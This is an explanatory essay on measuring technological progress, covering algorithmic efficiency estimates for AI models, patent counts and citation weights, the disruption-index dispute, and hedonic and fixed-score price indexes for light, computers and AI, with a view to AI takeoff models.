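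Small differences in k change the result greatly because the calculation divides by k inside an exponent. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives 4-fold a year, LLaMA 3.1 gives 20-fold, and the full range is 1 to 50. Tracking the models with the best recipes, instead of those with the highest scores, raises the central estimate from 6 to 9. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the 6-fold figure and treats the gain as if developers had acquired more chips.

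Tracking the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute gives much higher figures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16- to 60-fold a year this way. A reader replied under the post that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are thought to have made up for inefficient algorithms with a lot of compute. If the first model to reach a level used far more compute than necessary, progress will look very fast when the next few models reach it with less. Later developers do save that compute, but the saving is weak evidence of how fast the best algorithms improve.

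At the low end, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which programmers compete to train a small model of roughly fixed size to a fixed loss as fast as possible on the same hardware. Efficiency at the scale of GPT-2 rose about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, or 2.2-fold with a rough allowance for better training data. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold over those seven years.

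| Estimate | What stays fixed | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Loss, size and data of a small model | 1.6× |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Loss of GPT-2 | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts | about 3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark score | 6× |
| Epoch AI | Capability, with all training counted | 10× |
| MIRI | Score of the cheapest model at each level | 16–60× |

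The 10-fold figure is Anson Ho's personal best guess, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho adds that the guess might be different on another day.

A takeoff model with one value of A for each date hides large differences between models, even if that value is a perfect average. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates progress shared across the industry from the advantages of particular companies and models. Shared progress was equivalent to a roughly 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the training compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold. In one version of the analysis, the model-specific advantage alone differed 186-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

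### Gains that grow with scale

The most serious objection to effective compute concerns the multiplier. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain, but those they found in small models explained far less than the whole gain.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time. They replaced components of a small modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with older versions and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2-fold each. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from the older LSTM design, gives 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold.

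They then trained each design at several sizes. A modern Transformer and one without the later refinements improved at nearly the same rate as compute grew, so the refinements reduced the compute needed by about the same proportion at every size. The LSTM improved more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

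A gap like this keeps growing because loss falls faster with compute under the new algorithm than under the old one. Suppose the removable part of the loss falls as C^(−p) under the old algorithm and as C^(−q) under the new one, where C is compute. To reach the same loss, the old algorithm needs more compute than the new one by a factor proportional to C^(1 − p/q), where C is the compute the old algorithm uses. If p and q are equal, this factor is constant, and effective compute can represent the new algorithm as a fixed multiplier on compute. If q is a third larger than p, the exponent is 1/4, so the factor grows tenfold with every ten-thousandfold increase in compute.

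Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers gives a 352-fold efficiency gain. Another 3.7-fold comes from the 2022 "Chinchilla" correction to an earlier rule that had led developers to make models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Everything else contributes 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and Chinchilla gains both grow with scale, and together they account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms.

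The same eleven years of research therefore yield different amounts of progress at different sizes. The total in the middle row below comes from Gundlach's later article, and the other two totals come from the original study.

| Training compute | Total gain, 2012–2023 | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | about 20× | 1.3× |
| 10^18 FLOP | 155× | 1.6× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3,360× | 2.1× |

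Someone training models at the smallest of these sizes gained less from algorithms than from hardware, which improves about 32-fold in a decade under Moore's law.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) illustrates the consequence with a hypothetical example. Developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their training runs until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times larger at 2025 training sizes than at 2018 sizes, the usual method records a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though the algorithms stayed the same after the switch.

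The measured rate also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the rate relative to those is zero.

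The extrapolation is uncertain. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the curves extend several orders of magnitude beyond the data. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, and better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. The 3,360-fold total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Scale also cannot explain all of the progress, because models kept improving during 2025 without much growth in training compute. The exact exponents may well change, but a single multiplier is unlikely to fit.

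### Data, post-training and reasoning

Some of the residual comes from better data. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. The researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat now matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from fitting the software to the chips and 8-fold from data. These are guesses, but they imply that learning algorithms may account for little of a large saving.

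The gain from data doesn't seem to be a fixed multiplier either. Gundlach estimates that newer text let Karpathy match the largest GPT-2 with about a third or a quarter of the original amount of text, and the smallest with about a tenth. Part of this gain comes from using the text better, since OpenAI probably trained on the same text many times.

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute, an apparent gain of more than thirtyfold, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. As Epoch AI notes, distillation also reduces the compute needed for an existing level of capability without giving access to a higher one, so it would be a mistake to multiply the compute of the largest training run by thirty to estimate its effective compute.

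Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or problem solver, is harder still to count because developers publish little about the compute it uses. According to an early estimate, the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the shift as an improvement as big as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. The tenfold figure leaves out the extra computation that goes into every answer. That matters in a takeoff model because a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run fewer automated researchers if each one thinks for longer.

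Some improvements may not be equivalent to any amount of extra compute used with older algorithms. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Davidson's framework assumes that the algorithms of 2020, given enough FLOP, could have produced an AI able to do every cognitive task, but nobody can test that assumption at 10^36 FLOP.

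### What the unit is good for

Effective compute still has an advantage over most measures of technology because its unit is physical. A FLOP is the same operation in 2014 and 2026, and counts of FLOP form a ratio scale. Effective compute also connects to scaling laws, which predict how far the loss will fall when a developer enlarges a training run without changing the method. Researchers can also test a claim that a new method is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute by training the old method with ten times the compute, which was never possible for Solow's A.

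Most of this still holds when gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues replace the multiplier with a function f(C), defined so that the new algorithm with C/f(C) FLOP matches the old one with C. A gain is then well defined once the size and the reference algorithm are stated. But one can no longer multiply gains measured at different sizes, or extrapolate a gain to sizes that nobody has tried. Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can be more efficient than Transformers in small models, so even the ranking of algorithms can depend on size.

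In takeoff models, errors in measuring software efficiency distort r, the returns to research. Many estimates of r assume that software efficiency grows 3-fold a year. If the true figure is 10-fold, efficiency has been growing about twice as fast (ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3), and r roughly doubles. But if half of the measured doublings came from larger training runs instead of new ideas, r falls by half, back to about the original estimate. This second correction matters most in a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, where developers can no longer gain efficiency by scaling up training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

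In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho weighs the two corrections and concludes that a software-driven explosion is less likely than it had seemed, but still possible. Automated researchers might find ideas that help at a fixed size, or might make more progress by improving data. The outcomes of the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* depend heavily on the rate of efficiency progress when chips and human researchers are held constant. An explosion occurred in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

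## Patent counts as a measure of invention

The Solow residual and effective compute both infer technological progress from whatever the measured inputs don't explain. Economists have also tried to measure invention directly by counting patents. A patent gives an inventor the right, for a limited period, to stop others from making or using a new device or process. Patent offices have published their totals for more than a century, and an examiner checks that each invention is new and potentially useful. *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (Griliches, 1990) surveys what economists had learned from these records, which it compares to "a mirage" in a "desert of data".

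In the early 1950s, the economist Jacob Schmookler hoped that patents would explain the growth of American productivity. He found little correlation between the two, and came to treat patents as a measure of how much inventive work people were doing. This measure was still useful because general statistics on research and development (R&D) spending did not exist before the late 1950s.

Later studies supported his change of mind. Across firms, R&D spending typically accounts for about 90% of the variation in patent numbers. Within one firm over time, it accounts for only about 30%, partly because most R&D money goes into developing inventions that the firm has already patented. In the growth law, a patent count seems closer to research input, S, than to the level of technology, A.

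### Patent offices and the shrinking yardstick

Patent applications in the United States barely fell during the 1970s. The number of patents granted fell further, and some observers took this as a sign that technological opportunities were running out. Griliches calculated how many patents the patent office would have granted with a constant approval rate of 65% and constant delays, and the result was almost flat throughout the decade. Actual grants rose and fell roughly in proportion to the number of examiners. The sharpest dip came in 1979, when the office had no budget to print the patents it had approved.

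Standards for granting patents also differ between countries. Until the mid-1970s, the French office granted over 90% of applications, while the German office granted about 35%, so German patents had met a much stricter standard.

The longer trend is harder to interpret. Patent applications by Americans peaked in the late 1920s and were roughly flat after the Second World War, while companies' real R&D spending grew by about 5% a year. Research may have become less productive, or each patent may have come to represent more invention. In support of the second explanation, Schmookler pointed to courts that had turned against corporate patents, longer delays, and the rise of industries that relied on secrecy or on being first to market. Griliches added that rising wages made it more expensive to deal with the patent system, so firms may have stopped applying for patents on minor inventions.

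Some European evidence supports the second interpretation. Between 1965 and 1975, patents per scientist fell sharply in Britain, France and Germany, but the estimated total value of patent rights per scientist hardly changed in Britain and Germany and fell only slightly in France. Griliches thought that patent counts had probably come to capture less of the invention taking place, so they could not show whether research had diminishing returns.

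Even if every patent represented an equally good idea, a modeller would have to decide how much one patent adds to A. Suppose the number of new patents each year stays constant while research input grows by 5% a year. If each patent raises A by a fixed percentage, so that A grows by, say, 2% a year, the returns to research are 2/5 = 0.4. If each patent instead adds a fixed amount, the growth rate of A keeps falling, and the estimated returns fall towards zero. Griliches expected a patent's effect to lie between these two cases. An invention can cut costs by the same percentage in a large economy as in a small one, but large economies also make more kinds of products, and each invention improves only some of them.

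### Inventions without patents

Many inventors never apply for a patent. The economic historian Petra Moser studied how common this was using the catalogues of the 1851 world's fair at the Crystal Palace in London, which listed exhibits with and without patents. Only about 11% of the British exhibits were patented. The share was much higher for machinery, which rivals could copy by looking at it, than for chemicals, whose makers could often keep a recipe secret. Counting only patents would therefore overstate British inventors' interest in machinery.

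The effect of industry is sometimes hard to predict. In a survey of American firms in the 1980s, drug companies gave patents the highest rating as protection against copying, while paper companies rated them slightly below average. Yet drug companies had far fewer patents per dollar of R&D than paper companies. Griliches explains that good protection encourages firms to spend more on research as well as to patent more, so both parts of the ratio rise.

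Assigning patents to industries creates further errors. Early official tables showed Japanese inventors' aircraft patents rising rapidly, although Japan had only a rudimentary aircraft industry. The officials who compiled the tables had counted every engine patent under both cars and aircraft, and nearly all the Japanese engines were for cars.

### How unequal patents are

In 1957 researchers surveyed the owners of a random sample of American patents. Among patents in current use whose owners reported a gain, the average gain was $577,000 but the median was about $25,000. With patents that had earned nothing, lost money or not yet found a use included, the average was about $112,000 and the median was close to zero.

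Renewal decisions also suggest that patents vary widely in value. In many European countries, owners must pay every year to keep a patent in force, and they let about half of all patents lapse within ten years even though the fees are low. From these decisions, the economists Mark Schankerman and Ariel Pakes estimated that an average patent right in Britain or France was worth about $7,000, while the top 1% were worth more than $70,000. Between 5% and 10% of patents accounted for half the total value. These figures cover only the legal right to exclude competitors. The invention itself may be worth much more, especially to its users.

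One might hope that such differences average out over many patents. Griliches worked out how far they do for a single firm. Suppose that the number of patents a firm receives in a year varies by chance around an average of n (following a Poisson distribution), and that the value of each patent is an independent draw with mean m and standard deviation T·m. Then

variance of total value = n·m² + n·(T·m)²

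The first term comes from changes in the number of patents and the second from differences in their value. The number therefore explains 1/(1 + T²) of the year-to-year variation in what the firm's patents are worth. Estimates of T run as high as 3.6, which makes the share 1/13.96, or about 7%. The share is the same for a firm with more patents, because n cancels out.

Patent counts work better when the differences between firms are much larger than chance would produce. Pakes estimated that noise makes up about a quarter of the variation in patent numbers between firms, but about 95% of the smaller fluctuations within a firm over time. A forecaster who wants to know whether technology is speeding up or slowing down needs the noisier comparison over time.

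### Weighting patents by citations

Each American patent cites earlier patents on related technology, and examiners add many of these citations. A patent that many later patents cite has presumably opened a productive line of work. In *A Penny for Your Quotes*, Trajtenberg (1990) tested whether citations also reflect economic value, using patents for computed tomography (CT) scanners, which produce cross-sectional images of the body. He collected all 456 American patents in the field from 1971 to 1986.

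The test required a measure of value that did not come from patents. Trajtenberg took it from his earlier study, *The Welfare Analysis of Product Innovations* (1989). That study estimated how much buyers would pay for each improvement, using the prices and features of the scanners on sale and more than 2,000 records of purchases by American hospitals. He measured the value of a year's innovations as how much better off buyers were with that year's range of scanners than with the previous year's, added up over current and expected future buyers. He left out the makers' profits because they were roughly zero across the industry.

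| Year | Patents | Patents plus citations | R&D, $ million | Value of innovations, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 21 | 199 | 23 | 6,926 |
| 1975 | 48 | 242 | 60 | 1,503 |
| 1976 | 66 | 235 | 96 | 5,959 |
| 1977 | 115 | 260 | 80 | 997 |
| 1978 | 71 | 126 | 64 | 79 |
| 1979 | 59 | 88 | 56 | 73 |

In Trajtenberg's study of CT scanners, a plain count of patents from 1973 to 1982 had a correlation of 0.01 with the value of innovations, allowing for a lag of three months between application and sale. Most of the gains from innovation had already come by the time patenting peaked in 1977. A count that gave each patent one point, plus one for every citation from a later CT patent, had a correlation of 0.64 with value. The plain count tracked research spending more closely, with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.58 for the weighted count. Trajtenberg compares a plain count to the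 number of working papers from an economics department, which depends on how many economists it employs and how hard they work.

The citations were as unequal as the values in the earlier surveys. Of the 456 patents, 215 had no citations from later CT patents, while the original patent by the scanner's inventor, Godfrey Hounsfield, had 72. Among scanner makers' own patents, giving extra weight to highly cited ones by raising each patent's citation count to the power of 1.3 increased the correlation with the gain to a typical buyer from 0.69 to 0.81.

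That exponent was fitted to only ten annual observations, so it may not apply to other technologies. Value and citations were also both concentrated in the early years. Older patents have had more time to collect citations, but Trajtenberg tested this explanation and found that age could not account for the pattern.

Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, in *Market Value and Patent Citations*, used 30 years of data on more than 4,800 American manufacturing firms. Citation-weighted patents tracked the firms' market value better than plain counts did, mainly because investors put a high value on firms with very highly cited patents. Market value reflects what a firm expects to earn from an invention, which may be a small part of what society gains from it.

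### Comparing the text of patents

Citations are of little use for studying nineteenth-century invention, because American patents did not list them systematically until 1947. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2018) instead compared the text of each patent with that of earlier and later patents. A patent scores highly if it is unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones, which suggests that it introduced an idea other inventors took up. They classed the highest-scoring patents as breakthroughs.

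Kelly and colleagues found that the scores predicted future citations and correlated strongly with market value. The correlation with market value is more informative, because citations and similar wording both show that later inventors worked on related things, so they could be correlated even if the work had little economic value. Neither check is available for the oldest patents, where the method is most needed. Using it there requires assuming that similar wording meant much the same in 1850 as in recent decades.

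### The dispute over disruption

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations for a different purpose, to measure whether new work replaces old work or builds on it. They studied 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents with the CD index (for "consolidation" and "disruption"):

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A patent's score is (F − B)/(F + B + R), where F is the number of later patents that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. If 10 later patents cite the patent alone, 4 cite it together with its references and 6 cite only the references, the score is (10 − 4)/20 = 0.3. The maximum score of 1 means that later patents cite the patent but none of its references. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) reports that the average score fell by around 90% over the decades, and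 the result received wide attention as evidence that innovation was slowing.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced much of the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a patent, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives the patent the maximum score of 1. The data contained about 142,000 patents and 972,000 papers with this score. A bug in the plotting software had dropped them from the published charts of how scores were distributed, but they remained in the averages. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents for 100 of the patents and 100 of the papers with no listed references, and found references in 98 of the patents and 93 of the papers. Entries with missing references became less common over time, so the average score fell as record-keeping improved.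 When the patents and papers that scored 1 were excluded, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, identified many missing patent citations at the beginning and end of the period. After correcting for them, they found rising disruption in several fields related to information technology. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) that the index is biased over time because reference lists grow longer. Later works become more likely to cite at least one of a patent's references, which lowers the patent's score even if inventors are just as original as before.

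Park, Leahey and Funk stand by their finding. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), they estimate that having no listed references raises a patent's score by 0.54 and a paper's by 0.69. After they separate out that effect, papers from the late 1960s still score about 0.01 lower than those from 1945. *Nature* published the critique and a reply on the same day in August 2026. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, the analysis in the reply used the critics' data, exclusions and statistical model and still showed a decline as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. The reply also included the objection that a fifth of the works in the critics' dataset were editorials, obituaries and other items that often have no references.

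VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, maintains that almost all of the decline disappears once the errors are corrected. According to the published critique, which has a more cautious title than the 2024 version, artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. Both sides could be right if some decline remains but is much smaller than the original figure. The comparison with Nobel laureates doesn't settle this because it doesn't show what share of the original decline remains. Curry and Waltman add that the main database of papers is closed, which makes independent checks difficult. In *Meta Morsels 3* (October 2026), Curry still described the dispute as not fully resolved.

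Even a confirmed decline would be weak evidence about A. The index is an average, so it falls if the number of patents doubles while the number of breakthroughs stays the same. As The Economist notes, the case that progress is getting more expensive also rests on productivity figures, which do not depend on this index.

### The parallel with AI benchmarks

Benchmark scores also depend on what people choose to record. Test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and AI developers decide which results to publish. If a benchmark gives every task equal credit, a routine task can raise a model's score as much as one that no earlier model could do. Similarly, a plain patent count gives Hounsfield's scanner the same weight as a minor refinement.

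Weighting the tasks may help, but weights calculated only from models' scores have the same limitation as citations, because they come from the records they are supposed to improve. Trajtenberg could test his weights because he had separate data on what hospitals bought and how much they paid. The equivalent for a takeoff model would be data on how much research AI systems with different scores complete.

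## Price indexes for light, computers and AI

National statisticians, like Trajtenberg, rely on what buyers pay. Bread and haircuts have no common physical unit, so statisticians measure an economy's output by weighting each product by what buyers spend on it. A single number for AI capability also has to combine things that improve at different rates, such as writing code and choosing which experiments to run, and it depends heavily on how they are weighted.

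### The index number problem

Suppose a company sells two AI services, coding and judgement. Over a few years, its coding output rises 10-fold and its judgement output rises 1.2-fold. Customers at first spend equal amounts on the two. By the end, they spend 20% of their money on coding and 80% on judgement, because coding has become so plentiful that its price has fallen by 97% relative to the price of judgement.

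Economists have several formulas for the growth of total output. In the table, x is the factor by which the output of a service has grown, and s₀ and s₁ are its shares of spending at the start and the end.

| Index | Formula | Calculation | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | sum of s₀ · x | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1.2 | 5.6 |
| Paasche | 1 / (sum of s₁ / x) | 1 / (0.2/10 + 0.8/1.2) | 1.46 |
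| Fisher | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) | √(5.6 × 1.46) | 2.86 |
| Törnqvist | product of x^((s₀ + s₁)/2) | 10^0.35 × 1.2^0.65 | 2.52 |

The Laspeyres index values the output of both periods at the starting prices, when coding was expensive, so the tenfold rise in coding output dominates. The Paasche index uses the final prices, at which coding is so cheap that ten times as much of it adds little. The two results differ by a factor of almost four, although both are calculated from the same data on prices and quantities. A price index uses the same formulas with price changes in place of x. Statisticians divide the growth of spending by the price index to get the growth of output, so if the index is too high, measured output is too low by the same factor.

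In 1976 the economist Erwin Diewert gave a reason to prefer the Fisher and Törnqvist formulas. Suppose customers value the services according to some function f(coding, judgement), which doubles when both outputs double, and they spend their money to maximize f. Diewert looked for indexes that equal the growth of f but can be calculated from prices and quantities alone. Laspeyres and Paasche do so only in extreme cases, such as when customers always use the two services in the same proportions. The Fisher index does so when f is the square root of a quadratic expression in the two outputs, and the Törnqvist index does so when the logarithm of f is quadratic in their logarithms. Functions of either type can closely approximate any smooth f near a given point, including how readily customers replace one service with the other as prices change. Diewert called an index "superlative" if it equals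 the growth of a function this flexible.

The numbers in the example fit a simple f, in which a 1% fall in the relative price of coding always raises its relative use by about 0.6%. With that f, the true growth factor is 2.46. The Törnqvist result is too high by 2%, the Fisher result by 16%, and the Laspeyres result by more than 100%. Diewert's argument guarantees accuracy only for small changes, so it does not cover a tenfold rise.

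Many statistical agencies therefore calculate growth over short periods and multiply the results into a chain. With very short periods, the growth rate of a chained index is the average of the components' growth rates, weighted by current spending shares, much as in Solow's subtraction. In 1973 the economist Charles Hulten worked out when the result depends on the path between the two dates. The path doesn't matter if an f of Diewert's kind exists, stays the same throughout and accounts for every change in relative prices. In the example, the chain then reaches 2.46 whether coding or judgement improves first.

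Now suppose the shift in spending from 50/50 to 20/80 comes from a change in customers' tastes. If all the gain in coding comes before the shift and all the gain in judgement after it, the chained index rises by a factor of 10^0.5 × 1.2^0.8 = 3.66. In the opposite order, it rises by a factor of 1.2^0.5 × 10^0.2 = 1.74. This dependence on order would be a serious defect in a takeoff model, where A has to describe an AI system as it is now. Two identical systems could have different values of A because their developers had improved the skills in a different order.

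### Light

These formulas compare the same products at two dates, but few products last for two centuries. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1996) avoided this problem by pricing light itself instead of the candles, oil and bulbs that produce it. His index goes back to Babylonian times.

The lumen is a unit of light output. An ordinary 60-watt bulb produces 860 lumens. A lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour. For each kind of lamp, Nordhaus calculated the price of 1,000 lumen-hours from the lamp's light output per unit of energy and the price of that energy. HumanProgress, a website about long-run living standards, lists some of the efficiency figures.

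| Source of light | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Spermaceti candle | 0.10 |
| Whale-oil lamp | 0.13 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 |

Between 1800 and 1992, the efficiency of lighting rose about 900-fold. Nordhaus also measured the price of light in working time. Prehistoric people had to work for about 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, to get 1,000 lumen-hours. By 1800 it took about five hours of work, and by 1992 less than half a second.

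Conventional price indexes missed nearly all of this. Nordhaus found that they had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the beginning of the nineteenth century, or by 3.6% to 3.9% a year. Such indexes follow the price of a candle, then of a cubic foot of gas, then of a kilowatt-hour. When households move from one product to the next, statisticians typically join the new series to the old one at the same level, so the extra light from the new product never counts as a price cut.

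Nordhaus chose lighting because it is a single service that has stayed much the same while the products supplying it changed. The service also has a physical unit, the lumen, though even the lumen weights each wavelength by how sensitive a standard human eye is to it. The weighting works because human eyes are much alike and have hardly changed since Babylon. Lumens leave out smoke, flicker and the risk of fire, but few people would say those omissions reverse the trend.

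Light still needs a weight when it is combined with other goods in an index. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) quotes an estimate that the world has spent 0.72% of its GDP on light for the past 300 years, and says the price of light fell 162,000-fold over 6,000 years. If light's share had been 0.72% for all 6,000 years, that fall would have raised a chained index of total output by only about 9%. (The article gives 90%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) If light were instead one of ten products with equal weights, the same fall in price would more than triple the index.

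### Computers

Computers do many jobs, and no physical unit measures them all. A simple way to build a price index for them is to follow the price of each model for as long as it stays on sale. This matched-model method never compares a new machine with the one it replaces, so if a new model is twice as good at the same price, the index doesn't change. Until the mid-1980s, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) assumed in the national accounts that computer prices were constant.

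IBM and the BEA then worked together on a better index, using a hedonic regression, a technique that Griliches had made popular with a study of car prices in 1961. The idea is to treat a product as a bundle of characteristics and estimate what buyers pay for each one. For computer processors, the main characteristics were speed and memory:

ln(price) = a + b₁ · ln(speed) + b₂ · ln(memory) + d_t

The coefficients b₁ and b₂ are the percentage increases in price that go with 1% more speed and 1% more memory, respectively. The term d_t varies by year and measures how far prices have moved for a machine with given characteristics. If d_t falls by 0.2 in a year, the index is multiplied by e^(−0.2), a fall of 18%. Suppose that b₁ is 0.7 and b₂ is 0.3, and that a new model has twice the speed and twice the memory of an old one. At last year's prices, the new model would have cost 2^0.7 × 2^0.3 =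 2 times as much as the old one. If it sells for the same price as the old one, its quality-adjusted price has halved.

The joint study found that processor prices fell by about 19% a year between 1972 and 1984 on the hedonic index, and by about 8.5% a year on a matched-model index. Over the twelve years, these rates compound to falls of 92% and about two thirds. The BEA adopted the hedonic indexes for computers at the end of 1985, which raised its estimates of real investment.

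Denison, who had disputed Jorgenson and Griliches's figures in the 1960s, objected to the new index in 1989. He argued that statisticians should measure capital by what it costs to produce. On that view, if computers improve at no extra cost, the benefit should count as higher productivity in the businesses that use them, not as more capital.

Another objection is that speed and memory are only proxies for usefulness. If a firm buys a computer to run its payroll, and next year's payroll software needs twice as many instructions for the same job, a machine twice as fast is no more useful. The hedonic index would still fall by about as much as if the software hadn't changed. Buyers wouldn't pay extra for speed unless it helped them, which is a good reason to trust the coefficients for comparing machines on sale at the same time. It is a weaker reason to think that a machine a hundred times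 as fast, sold years later, gives its owner a correspondingly larger benefit.

### Hedonic prices for AI

A price index for AI can use benchmark scores in the way that one for computers uses speed and memory. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 4,605 scores into one capability number per model, then regressed the logarithm of the price per token on that number and on the month. From January 2025 to July 2026, prices at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), while the prices of models already on sale fell by only 7% a year. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline at constant capability came from rising capability. Half of that decline came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

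Zhu then checked how much this result depends on the capability scale. Ten benchmarks link the scores of older and newer models. Six of them appeared to work differently for models released in different years, perhaps because some models had been trained on the questions. Zhu removed those six and estimated everything again. The ranking of models barely changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the estimated price decline shrank from 59% to 32% a year without correcting for errors in the capability estimates, and from 53% to 30% with a common correction. With Zhu's main method, it shrank from 40% to 29%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

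Of all the evidence on prices, this bears most directly on takeoff models. The two versions of the scale rank the models in almost the same order but space them differently, and the regression depends on the spacing. If one scale were the other multiplied by a constant, the regression coefficient would have adjusted and the price index would have stayed the same. A takeoff model that uses growth rates of A also depends on the spacing, so a modeller can't justify a capability scale just by showing that other scales rank the models in the same order.

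### The price of a fixed score

Another approach holds the score fixed, much as Nordhaus held the amount of light fixed, so the spacing between scores doesn't matter. *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman's (2026) study for Epoch AI with Luke Emberson, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. The search included different models, settings for how long a model reasons, and token limits. Since 2023, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

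In one case, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price fell 725-fold. That is more than 80-fold a year, so this case is far from typical.

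The rate varies widely around the average. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They also fell faster when a score had only recently been reached, at 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up. The decline can be uneven even within mathematics. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that costs on the FrontierMath benchmark changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

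Earlier studies produced a similar spread. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price per token fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

Epoch AI's 13-fold drop is much larger than Zhu's 40% fall, which is a 1.7-fold drop, but the two studies measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to answer a question at a fixed level, while Zhu tracks the price per token of models across the whole market. A model that needs fewer tokens for the same answer lowers the cost per answer but not the price per token. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but none of the results showed whether it had risen or fallen. That test covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set Epoch AI's lowest costs, so it couldn't confirm or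 refute the 13-fold figure.

Prices are an imperfect guide to technology because they fall when developers accept lower profits or sell at a loss, as well as when they improve their software or buy better chips. A fixed score also has no price until some model reaches it. After that, a falling price mostly reflects models becoming more efficient to run, so it doesn't help to value a model that can do research no earlier model could do at any price.

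### Money as a measure of capability

Economic indexes base their weights on what people pay. Households buy bread and haircuts separately, and computer buyers in the 1980s could choose between machines with more speed and machines with more memory. No market sets separate prices for an AI model's coding and its judgement, because customers pay for tokens from the whole model. One could try to estimate those prices with a hedonic regression that includes a separate score for each skill. But models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so it would be hard to separate each skill's effect on the price. Capability indexes such as the ECI instead base their weights on statistical patterns in the benchmark scores.

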